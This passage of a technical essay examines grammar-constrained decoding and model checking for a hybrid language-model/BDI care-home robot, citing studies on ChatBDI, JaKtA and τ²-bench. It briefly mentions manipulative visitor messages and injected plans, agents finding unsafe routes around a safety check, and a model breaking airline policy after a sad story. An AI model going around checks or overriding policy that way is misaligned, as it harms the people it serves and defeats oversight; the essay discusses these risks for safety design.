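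An engineer without access to the source code could try to learn the grammar from examples. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) presents Autogrammar, an agent that reads documentation and the logs of a model that has trouble with a formal language. It proposes and revises grammars until one accepts all the valid examples and rejects all the invalid ones, or until it runs out of resources. On the tasks tested, its grammars did at least as well as a professionally maintained one. However, a grammar learned this way may lack predicates that appear in neither the logs nor the documentation, such as `smoke` if nobody has reported smoke yet, even though the robot's source code contains them.

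### How well ChatBDI fills in the literals

After ChatBDI picks the nearest literal from the list, a language model classifies the speech act and then fills in a JSON template with typed fields to produce the message's content. The template is part of the prompt, and Gatti and colleagues describe no mechanism that forces the model to follow it.

They scored each step separately on 229 sentences, at six temperatures from 0 to 1 (higher temperatures make token choice more random).

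| Task | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest literal | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Speech act | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Speech act and exact content | 17.5% | not reported |

The speech-act test covered only `tell`, `askOne` and `askAll` (which requests all matching answers). It did not include `achieve`, so it did not measure how often a model would mistake a remark for an order. Most errors came from questions phrased as statements and from commands such as "tell me", where the verb suggests `tell` but the user is asking for information.

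The 17.5% is close to the 16% expected if errors in speech act and content were independent. Both figures probably overstate the accuracy of the whole pipeline, because the content test gave the model literals that already had the right predicate name. In actual use, the search for the nearest literal would sometimes return the wrong one. If those errors were also independent, about 15% of messages would be entirely right.

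How much of this would a grammar have fixed? Gatti and colleagues illustrate the kinds of error without counting them, so there is no exact answer, but the kinds themselves are fairly easy to sort:

| Error | Would a grammar prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong capital letter | yes |
| Missing or unnecessary quotation marks | yes |
| Predicate name outside the vocabulary | yes |
| Variable where a constant belongs | yes, but the model may then choose the wrong constant |
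| Wrong predicate from the vocabulary | no |
| Wrong speech act | only if the grammar allows just one |

Gatti and colleagues expect that simple post-processing could repair many errors in capitalization and quotation marks. The outputs probably had other errors too, because they differed from the correct answers by 15 characters on average, while a wrong capital letter accounts for only one character and a missing pair of quotation marks for two.

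Choosing the nearest literal also limits ChatBDI to one literal per message, but "Mrs Ahmed is on the kitchen floor" contains two, `fallen(ahmed)` and `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)`. The robot's grammar lets the model write as many as the message requires. Selecting likely literals first might still help an agent with thousands of predicates, because listing them all would make the prompt very long. The selection should keep several candidates, because a grammar built from only the nearest literal would exclude the right answer in the 17% of cases where that literal is wrong.

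### Names the model may invent

Some designers deliberately leave part of the vocabulary open. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues use a language model to write plans for goals that an agent has no plan for. They built the system in JaKtA, a Kotlin-based language for AgentSpeak-style agents. The new plans may use only the agent's existing actions, because an action calls software or hardware that only a programmer can provide. The plans should reuse known goals and beliefs where these help, but the model may also invent new ones.

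The example is a robot on a grid that has to reach an object called home. A good set of plans would have it stay put if home is in its cell, move there if home is in a neighbouring cell, and otherwise step in a random free direction and try again. The model can generate a new goal, `random_free_dir`, for picking that direction. The robot has no plan for the new goal, so it queries the model for one. Generating new goals lets the model break a task into parts.

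Invented beliefs are riskier. Suppose the model writes a plan for the care-home robot with the context `dizzy(P)`. No sensor reports dizziness and the grammar for incoming reports does not include it, so the plan never applies. If the context were `not dizzy(P)`, negation as failure would make it true for everyone, including residents who are dizzy.

To reduce such mistakes, Ciatto and colleagues have the programmer declare which goals and beliefs are "admissible" and explain each in ordinary language. In JaKtA's notation, a declaration for the care-home robot would look like this:

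```
admissible {
  +fact { "refused_help"("Person") }.meaning {
    "${args[0]} has refused help"
  }
}
```

The quoted text is a template. For the general declaration, it produces "Person has refused help", and for a particular belief it fills in the constant. JaKtA copies the results into the prompt. "Admissible" refers to the names the programmer has declared, but the software does not block others.

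Ciatto and colleagues ran the grid task five times with each of four models from late 2024 and early 2025. These are averages per run, except for the last column:

| Model | Invented goals | Invented beliefs | Known goals misused | Known beliefs misused | Runs that reached home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2 of 5 |
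| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |

Over all 20 runs, the models invented 16 goals and 13 beliefs, and they used a known predicate with the wrong meaning 11 times. A grammar could have blocked the 29 inventions but none of the 11 misuses, since the names were correct. The numbers are too small to rank the models, and misuse did not predict failure. GPT-4.1 misused a goal once per run on average and still reached home every time, whereas Gemini misused nothing and mostly failed.

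Battistini, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, the master's thesis behind the conference paper, ran the task 360 times and varied what the prompt explained. The models saw either the bare names, the names with their meanings, or the names with meanings and further remarks about the environment and the actions. The share of runs that reached home changed dramatically:

| Model | Names only | With meanings | With meanings and remarks |
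|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The result is relevant to constrained decoding because a mask contains only names, although writing plans is harder than translating a report and newer models would need less help. A mask can permit `refused_help`, but it doesn't specify whether the predicate covers somebody who refused lunch. That explanation has to go in the prompt, so an engineer should derive both a grammar and a glossary from the program.

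Battistini's own declarations also show how easily a handwritten list can omit a useful predicate. They list four beliefs, including `obstacle(Direction)`, but not `free(Direction)`, although the environment keeps sending the robot beliefs of that form. The models received `free` among the robot's current beliefs, and the example plans from DeepSeek and Gemini use it sensibly, but a grammar built from the declarations alone would have blocked it.

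JaKtA adds invented goals and beliefs to the agent's list, so the vocabulary grows as the agent runs. That suits a robot exploring an unknown place, but it would defeat the purpose of the care-home robot's fixed list. An engineer could still use invented goals and beliefs as suggestions for changing the program. If a model keeps generating `dizzy`, perhaps the program should include that predicate, along with a plan that uses it and a new proof.

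### What an ontology adds

Unlike a list of predicates with argument types, an ontology describes how the predicates relate to one another. It is a formal description of the classes of things in a domain and the relations between them, usually written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). An ontology for the care home could state that residents and nurses are both persons, that `in_room` relates a person to a room, and that only residents can refuse help. A grammar can encode these statements directly, with one rule for residents, one for nurses, and one for persons that allows either. Each predicate would refer to the appropriate rule, so the grammar would permit a statement that a nurse is in the kitchen but not one that a nurse refuses help.

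Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, review earlier work that put ontologies inside AgentSpeak. In a version by Moreira and colleagues, the agent can infer beliefs it wasn't given, check whether a new belief contradicts the ontology, and find plans through the class hierarchy as well as by unification. If the ontology placed `fallen` under a broader class `needs_attention`, a plan for `+needs_attention(P)` would respond to a fall. If it also declared `has_fallen` equivalent to `fallen`, the misnamed belief about Mrs Ahmed would have triggered the right plan. But somebody has to think of every synonym in advance, which a mask makes unnecessary because it blocks any predicate outside the allowed vocabulary.

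Type restrictions in OWL also don't necessarily exclude literals with arguments of the wrong type. If the ontology defines the first argument of `in_room` as a person, and the agent receives `in_room(kitchen,ahmed)`, an OWL reasoner infers that the kitchen is a person. It reports a contradiction only if the ontology also rules out anything being both a person and a room. A grammar with the same types prevents the literal from being generated.

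An ontology also does not determine how to write a fact as a predicate. In *The Gap Between BDI Agents and Semantic Hypermedia*, Burattini, Baiardi and colleagues point out that "Alice is a person" could become `type(alice, person)` or `triple(alice, type, person)`, and that developers have to choose. If they choose differently in different parts of a system, the plans and beliefs will not match. The paper concerns agents that move around the Web, where a closed list would be a serious limitation because new kinds of things and new actions can appear at any time. BDI programs normally run in a closed environment whose developer has anticipated the relevant situations. The care home is mostly like that, except that people may type things the developer did not anticipate.

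The BDI Ontology of Zuppiroli and colleagues has 22 classes and 71 relations, nearly all of which are restricted in what they can connect. It describes agents in general, with terms for beliefs, desires, intentions, plans and the reasons for them. An engineer could use it to record why the robot decided to stay with Mrs Ahmed, but it has no term for a fall.

In a small test, Zuppiroli and colleagues picked 13 cases by hand from a collection of everyday tasks and gave them to GPT-4o with and without the ontology in the prompt. In nine cases the model had to find contradictions, and in two of these the ontology led it to report some it had otherwise missed. One such contradiction was buying water filters while at work, which is debatable because people often order things from their desks. In the other four cases the model had to write descriptions in the ontology's terms, and the results were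 plausible. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and say that it does not fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt.

One of their printed examples is more useful here. The ontology has a relation called `fulfils`, but GPT-4o wrote `fulfills`, with a double l, even though the ontology was in the prompt. Any program that reads the output would treat these as unrelated names. This is the same kind of error as `has_fallen`, and a mask would have prevented it.

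### Token masking in existing systems

Other hybrid agents avoid such errors mainly by giving the language model a narrower task. Gatti and colleagues describe a robot by Frering, Steinbauer-Wagner and Holzinger (2025) in which GPT-4o translates spoken or written commands for a Jason agent. The prompt is domain-specific, and the only command the system interprets is `goto(X, Y)`.

Lilobot, a simulated bullied child with whom trainee counsellors practise before working for a child helpline, has a longer list but no arguments. In *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025), a language model matches each message to one of 38 intents, such as asking how the child feels, or returns "unknown". Its prompt includes the most similar of more than 2,000 labelled examples. The BDI program then updates the child's beliefs, for example about whether the counsellor can be trusted. On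 12 test messages containing 14 intents, the model found all 14, the older rule-based system 12, and the median human coder 13. This very small test suggests that choosing from a closed list is much easier than filling in arguments. When the model returns "unknown", a language model writes the child's reply without the BDI program, so the closed list limits the program's beliefs but doesn't constrain these replies.

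Published descriptions of ChatBDI, JaKtA's plan generator and Lilobot don't mention token masking, and neither does Gatti and colleagues' account of Frering's robot. All four systems rely on prompts. Battistini names constrained generation as an option but chose format instructions, partly out of concern that strict formats limit what a model can express. Other BDI systems may well use masking, particularly now that providers offer it as a setting.

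The closest measurement of what a grammar contributes comes from a system that isn't a BDI agent. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge claims about what somebody else believes. Participants watched a player search a maze for keys hidden in boxes and wrote sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty". A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, translated the sentences into a formal language, constrained by a grammar. The grammar engine used sequential Monte Carlo sampling, which develops several outputs in parallel and weights them, instead of plain masking.

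Ying and colleagues compared two formal languages that can express the same things. One has operators that resemble English, such as `believes`, `might` and `likely`. The other spells everything out as comparisons of probabilities. For 125 sentences, these are the shares of translations with the right meaning:

| Formal language | Without grammar | With grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles English | 69% | 91% |
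| Probability comparisons | 36% | 42% |

Without the grammar, the researchers took the most frequent of ten answers instead of weighting them, so the gain is not due to the grammar alone. Still, many of the unconstrained failures were syntax errors, which a grammar rules out. The rows differ even more than the columns. In the language of probability comparisons, the model translated the sentence about box 3 into a well-formed formula meaning that the box is empty and the player believes it is.

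The predicates that suit a BDI agent's program may not be the best ones for the language model. If the care-home program stored a refusal as `status(ahmed,4)`, a grammar could guarantee a number in the right range, but the model would still have to associate 4 with a refusal. It would be better to let the model write `refused_help(ahmed)` and convert it with a few lines of ordinary code.

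## Which verification obstacles a fixed vocabulary removes

A model checker can prove something about the care-home robot only if an engineer can specify every input that its core might receive. With an unconstrained language model, an input could be any string at all, which leaves far too much to explore. A fixed vocabulary reduces the inputs to a finite list and makes a short argument possible:

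1. The model checker proves that a property of the symbolic core holds for every sequence of inputs drawn from the vocabulary.
2. The constrained decoder lets only such inputs through.
3. So the property holds whatever the language model writes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises may not be true, and the properties a model checker can prove may not be the ones a care home needs.

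### Why the proof needs no model of the language model

The premise about the model checker is older than large language models. Dennis and colleagues established it for satellites whose agents got their beliefs from sensors. For the proof, they replaced everything outside the agent, including the sensors, with a small program that supplied beliefs at random. The model checker explores every possible outcome of each random choice, so the result holds for any combination of the listed beliefs, including those that only a faulty sensor would produce.

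A language model can take the sensors' place in this argument. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, prompt or error rate, because the model checker has already explored every series of reports the language model could produce. An engineer can therefore switch to a newer model without repeating the proof. A visitor who manipulates the model with a cleverly worded message can only make it produce a different series that the checker has also explored. *PerMIT* (2026), which describes a way to protect the long-term memory of language-model agents, uses a similar idea. It specifies the effect of every operation at the memory interface, which is possible because the interface is finite, and puts no restriction on how the model reasons.

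Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, illustrates the method with an agent that can perceive an obstacle and a path. That makes four combinations, and the model checker tests the agent's decision in each. The robot's two plans for a fall also depend on two facts:

| Believes `fallen(ahmed)` | Believes `refused_help(ahmed)` | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | nothing |
| no | yes | nothing |
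| yes | no | calls the nurse |
| yes | yes | stays with her |

The table is right for a single report, but reports arrive one after another and their order can matter. Suppose the engineer allows text to withdraw a refusal. Mrs Ahmed falls and refuses help, so the robot stays with her. Ten minutes later she changes her mind, and a new report removes `refused_help(ahmed)`. The robot's beliefs now match the row in which it should call the nurse. However, both plans respond only to the addition of `fallen(ahmed)`, which happened ten minutes ago, so the robot does nothing. A model checker would return this run as a counterexample, and the engineer could fix the program with one more plan:

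```
-refused_help(P) : fallen(P) <- call_nurse(P)
```

Dennis and colleagues found bugs of this kind in satellite code that had already gone through simulation and testing. In one case, the agent had fixed a thruster and then received information that it was broken again. They added plans to handle such cases.

Their proofs also assume that reasoning is instantaneous, so inputs change only when the agent acts. If the robot's software delivered a refusal after the core had chosen to call the nurse but before it placed the call, the proof would not cover that run. The simplest solution is to hold each new report until the core has acted on the previous one.

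### "Never" and "eventually"

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the robot never calls the nurse for anyone it believes has refused help. If no report ever arrives, the robot calls nobody and the property holds. But the robot would also never learn of Mrs Ahmed's fall, so the claim that a nurse will eventually come to her would be false.

An "eventually" property therefore needs a condition that brings in the input. For the robot, it could be

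□((B fallen(ahmed) ∧ ¬B refused_help(ahmed)) ⇒ ◇B nurse_called(ahmed))

The diamond means "now or at some later moment". Whenever the robot believes that Mrs Ahmed has fallen and does not believe that she has refused help, it will at some point believe that it has called the nurse. (This requires the plans to record `nurse_called(P)` after each call. Dennis and colleagues' rescue robot similarly records the messages it has sent.)

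To prove more than this, the engineer has to state assumptions about the world. Dennis and colleagues proved that if their rescue robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square of the grid. To conclude that the robot will find a trapped person, one must also assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays in one place. If the person can move, the proof fails, since the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

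The corresponding assumption for the care home is that whenever somebody reports a fall, the robot eventually believes it. Constrained decoding cannot guarantee this. The care-home grammar allows an empty report, so a model that always produced an empty report would still satisfy it.

### Counting the belief sets

The robot's vocabulary contains 12 possible facts, which give 4,096 belief sets. A third resident adds five facts, one for each of the three predicates about a person alone and one for each room. That makes 17 facts and 131,072 belief sets, 32 times as many. In general, a home with p residents and r rooms has 2^(3p + r + pr) belief sets.

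Even for two residents, the grammar allows infinitely many texts because lines can repeat. The robot's program should therefore turn each output into a set of facts before the core receives it, which leaves only 4,096 different reports. Sequences of reports can still be endless, but when two sequences lead to the same state, the model checker explores what happens next only once.

If reports only add facts, each fact either stays absent, is added, or stays present when a report arrives. With 12 facts, that makes 3¹² possible changes of belief, counting those in which nothing changes.

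| Home | Facts | Belief sets | Changes over one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 residents, 2 rooms | 12 | 4,096 | 531,441 |
| 3 residents, 2 rooms | 17 | 131,072 | 129,140,163 |
| 300 residents, 200 rooms | 61,100 | a number with 18,393 digits | a number with 29,153 digits |

The growth is a practical problem because model checkers for agent programs are slow. When Dennis and colleagues checked one satellite whose thrusters could not break, the check took 10 seconds and explored 33 states. A similar check with one breakable thruster took over 7 minutes and explored 2,890 states. With three breakable thrusters, it took 79 minutes and explored 16,609 states, even though the property was simpler. They used a laptop from the early 2010s, but a faster computer could handle only a few more facts because each new one can double the work.

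Other model checkers are faster than Agent Java PathFinder. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite a property that took 9 hours to verify in Agent Java PathFinder and 65 seconds in SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. They translate programs in their own agent language, vGOAL, into input for other fast checkers. A translated model is useful only if it behaves exactly like the program, so they had to prove that the two are equivalent. Agent Java PathFinder doesn't need this proof because it runs the program itself.

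An engineer can also reduce the number of belief sets. If each resident can be in only one room at a time, or in an unknown place, the 4,096 sets shrink to 2,304, provided the core deletes the old room when it records a new one. Leaving out facts that have no bearing on the property reduces the number even more. The rule about Mrs Ahmed's fall depends on the two facts in the earlier table, so four belief sets are enough if the engineer can show that nothing else in the program interferes. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fisher recommends keeping the agent as small as possible. He expects its rules to remain fairly transparent as their number grows, but the proof methods don't scale as well.

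### Numbers and free text

All these counts assume that every argument has a finite list of values. Suppose carers also report room temperatures, and the vocabulary gains `temperature(R,T)`, where `T` can be any number. There are then infinitely many possible facts, so the model checker can never try them all. An argument that accepts free text has the same effect. Limiting the text's length makes the list finite but does not help much, since an English keyboard can produce about 10¹⁹⁸ different strings of 100 characters.

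The engineer could restrict temperatures to whole degrees from −10 to 50. With at most one reading per room, each room has 62 possibilities, including no reading, and the two rooms together have 3,844. Multiplying by the original 4,096 gives about 15.7 million belief sets.

A threshold works much better than an exact value. Fisher and colleagues point out that an agent rarely needs the exact value from a sensor, only an alert when the value crosses some limit. If the robot's plans depend only on whether a room is too hot, one fact per room, `hot(R)`, is enough for the core. The robot then has 14 facts, which allow 16,384 belief sets. The language model can still write the temperature, and one line of ordinary code can compare it with the limit before anything reaches the core.

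Verification can handle free text if the core only passes it on. Dennis and colleagues could not list in advance the flight plan names that their satellite agents received from another component. But the agents forwarded the names without examining them, so the proof used a single placeholder, `plan`. The care-home robot could handle a carer's note to the nurse in the same way. This stops working once one of the robot's plans compares two notes or searches a note for a word. The proof also doesn't cover the note's effect on its reader, which matters if the reader is another language model.

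### The obstacles, one by one

Without a constraint, a language model can produce several kinds of output that a proof over the 4,096 belief sets does not cover:

| Obstacle | Example | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Message that the core cannot parse | `Mrs Ahmed seems to have fallen.` | the outcome depends on the error handling |
| Unknown predicate | `has_fallen(ahmed)` | no plan reacts |
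| Wrong number of arguments | `in_room(ahmed)` | the robot does not know which room to go to |
| Wrong type of argument | `smoke(ahmed)` | the robot leads nobody out |
| Goal instead of a fact | `achieve` with `unlock(front_door)` | the robot tries to unlock the door |
| Plan instead of a fact | `tellHow` with `+fallen(P) <- wait` | the robot has a plan that nobody verified |

A `tellHow` message, which in Jason adds a plan to the receiving agent, is the most serious obstacle in the table because the proof was about a program without that plan. Unknown predicates are also an obstacle because there are infinitely many of them. A core that stored them all could have infinitely many belief sets, even if its plans ignored every unknown predicate.

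A constraint removes all six obstacles, as long as the surrounding program treats every output as a `tell`.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 structured-output tasks. Without a constraint, four of them satisfied the schema on only 79% to 93% of the tasks. With Outlines or XGrammar, all five satisfied it on every task. On one task, two models had written prices as text instead of numbers, and the constraint eliminated this error. It did not help a model that left out one of two required function calls, because the schema accepted a single call. Fourteen handmade tasks are a small sample, but the robot's schema is at least as simple as most schemas of this kind.

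### What might still get past the decoder

The premise about the decoder holds only if the engine blocks every output outside the vocabulary. Geng and colleagues say that an engine "truly covers" a schema if it allows exactly the valid outputs. They could not measure this because a schema can have infinitely many possible outputs, and a test can try only some of them. Their benchmark provides evidence that an engine is reliable, and sometimes evidence that it is not, but it cannot prove that the engine blocks every invalid output. The robot's program therefore still needs to check each literal against the list of twelve.

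If the output is cut off just before the refusal, the robot may call a nurse Mrs Ahmed did not want. The "never" property still holds, because it covers only people the robot *believes* have refused.

An edit to the program is a more likely cause of trouble. Suppose an engineer renames `refused_help` to `declined_help` in the plans but forgets to update the grammar. The language model keeps producing `refused_help(ahmed)`, which no plan uses, and `not declined_help(ahmed)` is always true, so the robot calls the nurse for everyone who falls. If the engineer runs the model checker again with a list of inputs taken from the new program, the proof will succeed, because the list omits `refused_help(ahmed)` and includes `declined_help(ahmed)`, which the grammar prevents the language model from producing.

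To prevent this, the model checker must explore every input that the grammar allows. Exploring extra inputs that can't occur does no harm to "never" properties. But an "eventually" property about the real world could fail if it depended on an input that the grammar no longer allowed. Agent Java PathFinder runs before deployment, as Luckcuck and colleagues note, so its results don't cover later edits. The best safeguard is to generate both lists of inputs from the same file whenever the program changes, run the proof again, and prevent the robot from starting if the versions differ.

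The core may also receive inputs that never pass through the decoder. Dennis and colleagues state that their proofs don't cover messages from unknown agents or corrupted messages. If the care-home robot accepts Jason messages over a network, an intruder could send it a `tellHow` directly, and a constraint on the language model wouldn't block it.

### Why not just reject bad output?

For "never" properties, a validator that checks each finished output and discards any that falls outside the vocabulary would give the same guarantee as constrained decoding. The core would receive either a permitted report or nothing, and receiving nothing has the same effect as receiving an empty report, which the proof already covers.

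A validator is also easier to trust, because looking up a literal in a list of twelve takes only a few lines of code, whereas a grammar engine is a large program. The safety case should therefore rest on the validator even if the decoder is constrained. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives another reason to keep a validator. JSON Schema cannot express some checks, such as whether a stated count matches the number of items in a list.

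Masking adds availability, meaning that a usable report normally arrives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of parsing failures and retries as its main benefit. Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models without masking. He gave them a schema in the prompt, validated their answers and let them retry up to three times, with the error message included. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. Each run had three steps, so a perfect model would have needed three attempts. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

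If failures were independent, a 28% failure rate would leave about one step in 160 without a valid answer after four attempts. But a model often repeats a mistake, so the figure could be higher. Error messages don't always help. The most common failure was a line of three backticks, which marks a block of code, before the JSON. Removing the backticks made only 48% of these outputs valid. The rest had other errors that the error message had not mentioned, mostly text that was too long. Verma's schemas were stricter than the robot's, with length limits and patterns for names, so the robot would probably fail much less often.

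Blocking bad outputs can protect people and still leave a system nearly useless. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. A safety check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and its agents chose their own actions, whereas the care-home robot's language model cannot.

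Rejection has one advantage over masking because it makes problems visible. In Verma's experiment, identifiers had to begin with a letter. When asked to name an entity after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which the validator rejected. The rejection revealed that the rule was at fault because it did not suit street addresses. A mask would have forced the model to begin with a letter, and probably nobody would have noticed the problem.

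The same could happen in the care home when a new resident, Mr Jones, is not yet in the vocabulary. A model without a mask might write `fallen(jones)`. The validator would reject it, and the program could alert the staff, who would find Mr Jones and then add him to the list. With a mask, the model has to name another resident or leave out the fall. If the home runs its own model, the engineer can recover some of the lost information by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step. An unusually high figure suggests that the model would otherwise have written something the vocabulary lacks.

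### What the robot believes and what is true

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is about beliefs. The model checker can prove that if the robot believes `fallen(ahmed)`, and has no belief that she refused help, it calls the nurse. It cannot prove that the robot calls the nurse if Mrs Ahmed has fallen. For that, the engineer would need some further assumptions:

- somebody reports the fall
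- the language model translates the report correctly
- the call reaches the nurse

Constrained decoding cannot guarantee a correct translation. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), for example, shows tool calls that satisfy their schema but contain the wrong location.

"Never" properties also need an assumption when they refer to the world rather than to the robot's beliefs. The robot never calls the nurse for somebody it *believes* has refused, even if no report arrives. To guarantee that it never calls her for somebody who *has* refused, the engineer must assume that every refusal reaches the belief base in time. A wrongly recorded refusal would not violate this guarantee, but it would stop the robot from calling the nurse for somebody who needed her.

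Fisher and colleagues defend proofs about beliefs by comparing the agent to a person. We don't usually blame someone for not knowing a fact they could not have known, if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest choice. The comparison helps locate a fault, although Mrs Ahmed gets the same unwanted visit wherever the fault lies. If the robot ignores a refusal that is in its belief base, the program is wrong, and if the refusal never got there, the engineer should look at the translation.

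Dennis and colleagues wanted to extend their method with probabilities, so that a proof could start from the assumption that sensor data are correct 98% of the time. A similar proof for the care home would need a measured error rate for the language model's translations. That rate could change with each new model or way of phrasing a report, so it would need to be measured again when the model changed, but the proof about the core would not need repeating.

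### Rules that the language model cannot misapply

A proof about beliefs is still valuable, because a language model can understand a situation perfectly well and then apply the rules wrongly. Winikoff (2026), in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, looked for such errors in τ²-bench, a test in which a language model acts as a customer-service agent and another plays the customer. He examined 50 published conversations in which the Qwen3-Max model worked for an airline. It failed in seven:

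| What went wrong | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Misapplied the airline's policy | 3 |
| Passed the customer to a human unnecessarily | 2 |
| Apparently cancelled three flights instead of two | 1 |
| Unclear why the benchmark counted it as a failure | 1 |

The policy let customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, but in one failure the model allowed a later cancellation because it compared the dates and ignored the times. In another, a customer described a very difficult situation, and the model then made a ticket change that the policy prohibited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the same three tasks and made similar mistakes in others. Winikoff concludes that policy failures were fairly common and that simple symbolic checks would have prevented them.

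Seven failures are a small sample, and both models are now old, so newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. A symbolic core prevents these mistakes whichever model is used, because the core applies the rules instead of the model. It would always compare the times correctly, and a sad story could not change its plans. In the care home, a persuasive visitor cannot talk the robot out of respecting a refusal that is in its belief base. A core would have helped much less with the surplus cancellation, where the model had to work out which flights the customer meant.

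Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks when a language model makes the plans. They excluded systems in which the model only processes language for an otherwise classical program. The care-home robot is a system of this kind, and its guarantees are possible because it leaves so few decisions to the language model.

Winikoff calls safety-critical domains "a poor match for LLMs", because the models can fail in unexpected ways and nobody can guarantee their behaviour. The closed-input argument only partly answers this objection. Closing the input limits the language model's failures to choosing the wrong one of 4,096 sets of facts, but one of those sets is empty, and choosing it may be the most dangerous error when a resident is on the floor. A care home should therefore keep its call buttons and fall sensors and connect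 them directly to the core, so that the nurse's arrival never depends on a language model alone. It should also consider carefully whether to let typed text record a refusal, because under the present plans a mistaken `refused_help(ahmed)` would override the fall sensor.

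## Semantic errors that well-formed output can still contain

The care-home grammar allows 4,096 sets of facts, but only one correctly translates the report that Mrs Ahmed is on the kitchen floor and told Mrs Brown not to call anyone. The other 4,095 are semantic errors, which are well-formed outputs that misstate the report. Neither constrained decoding nor the validator rules out any of them.

### Seven kinds of error

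The correct output is `fallen(ahmed)`, `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)` and `refused_help(ahmed)`, and it makes the robot stay with Mrs Ahmed. A semantic error changes the output and usually the robot's actions. In the last row, the carer instead typed "Mrs Ahmed fell in the kitchen last week."

| Kind of error | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | `asked_for_help(ahmed)` instead of `fallen(ahmed)` | `go_to(kitchen)` |
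| Wrong argument | `refused_help(brown)` instead of `refused_help(ahmed)` | `call_nurse(ahmed)` |
| Reversed meaning | `asked_for_help(ahmed)` instead of `refused_help(ahmed)` | `call_nurse(ahmed)` and `go_to(kitchen)` |
| Omission | `refused_help(ahmed)` is missing | `call_nurse(ahmed)` |
| Fabrication | `smoke(kitchen)` is added | `stay_with(ahmed)` and `lead_out(ahmed,kitchen)` |
| Contradiction | `asked_for_help(ahmed)` is added | `stay_with(ahmed)` and `go_to(kitchen)` |
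| Lost qualification | `fallen(ahmed)` and `in_room(ahmed,kitchen)` for a past fall | `call_nurse(ahmed)` |

Every row satisfies both properties that the model checker proved. The robot never calls the nurse for somebody it believes has refused help, because in the four rows where it calls the nurse, it does not believe that Mrs Ahmed has refused. It does believe that Mrs Ahmed has fallen, so the "eventually" property requires the unwanted call, and the proof guarantees that the robot will make it.

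The wrong argument causes two harms. The nurse comes to Mrs Ahmed against her wishes, and `refused_help(brown)` stays in the belief base because no plan removes it. If Mrs Brown falls a month later and wants the nurse, the robot will stay with her and call nobody. The grammar's argument types don't prevent the error, since both women are persons.

The model can choose a predicate that means the opposite of the input, for example by overlooking the "not" in "not to call anyone". It can't reverse a meaning by dropping a negation sign, because the care-home grammar has no negative literals.

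The contradiction is harmless here because Mrs Ahmed is in the kitchen anyway. An AgentSpeak interpreter only matches literals, so contradictory beliefs trigger more plans rather than entailing every statement, as they would in classical logic. The error would be worse if Mrs Ahmed had asked for help and the output placed her in both the kitchen and the bedroom, because the robot might then go to the bedroom.

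The model may drop a qualification, recording a past fall as a present one or turning "If Mrs Ahmed falls again, ring her daughter" into `fallen(ahmed)`. It may also record hearsay as fact, as when Mrs Brown only thinks she heard a fall. The vocabulary cannot express past events, conditions or hearsay, so the safest translation of last week's fall is an empty report. Even the correct translation of the original report omits the source of the information. The carer is passing on what Mrs Ahmed told Mrs Brown, but the robot receives only `refused_help(ahmed)`.

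The kinds of error have different causes, but every wrong output lacks some of the correct facts, contains extra ones, or both. Of the 4,095 wrong outputs for the original report, 7 only leave something out, 511 only add something, and 3,577 do both. For example, writing `refused_help(brown)` instead of `refused_help(ahmed)` leaves out one fact and adds another. The nurse comes because of the missing fact, as she would if nothing had been added.

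*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) uses a similar classification for translations into first-order logic, a formal language with quantifiers such as "every" and connectives such as "and" and "if". It distinguishes mistranslation, fabrication, omission and contradiction. Its mistranslations include confusing "every" with "some" or "and" with "if", and reversing the direction of an "if". These three mistranslations cannot occur in the care-home output, because it is a plain list of facts. A simple grammar therefore prevents some semantic errors as well as syntactic ones. Its argument types also prevent the swapped arguments in `in_room(kitchen,ahmed)`, but they would not prevent a swap in a predicate such as `helped(P,Q)`, which takes two persons.

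### Why omissions are the hardest to notice

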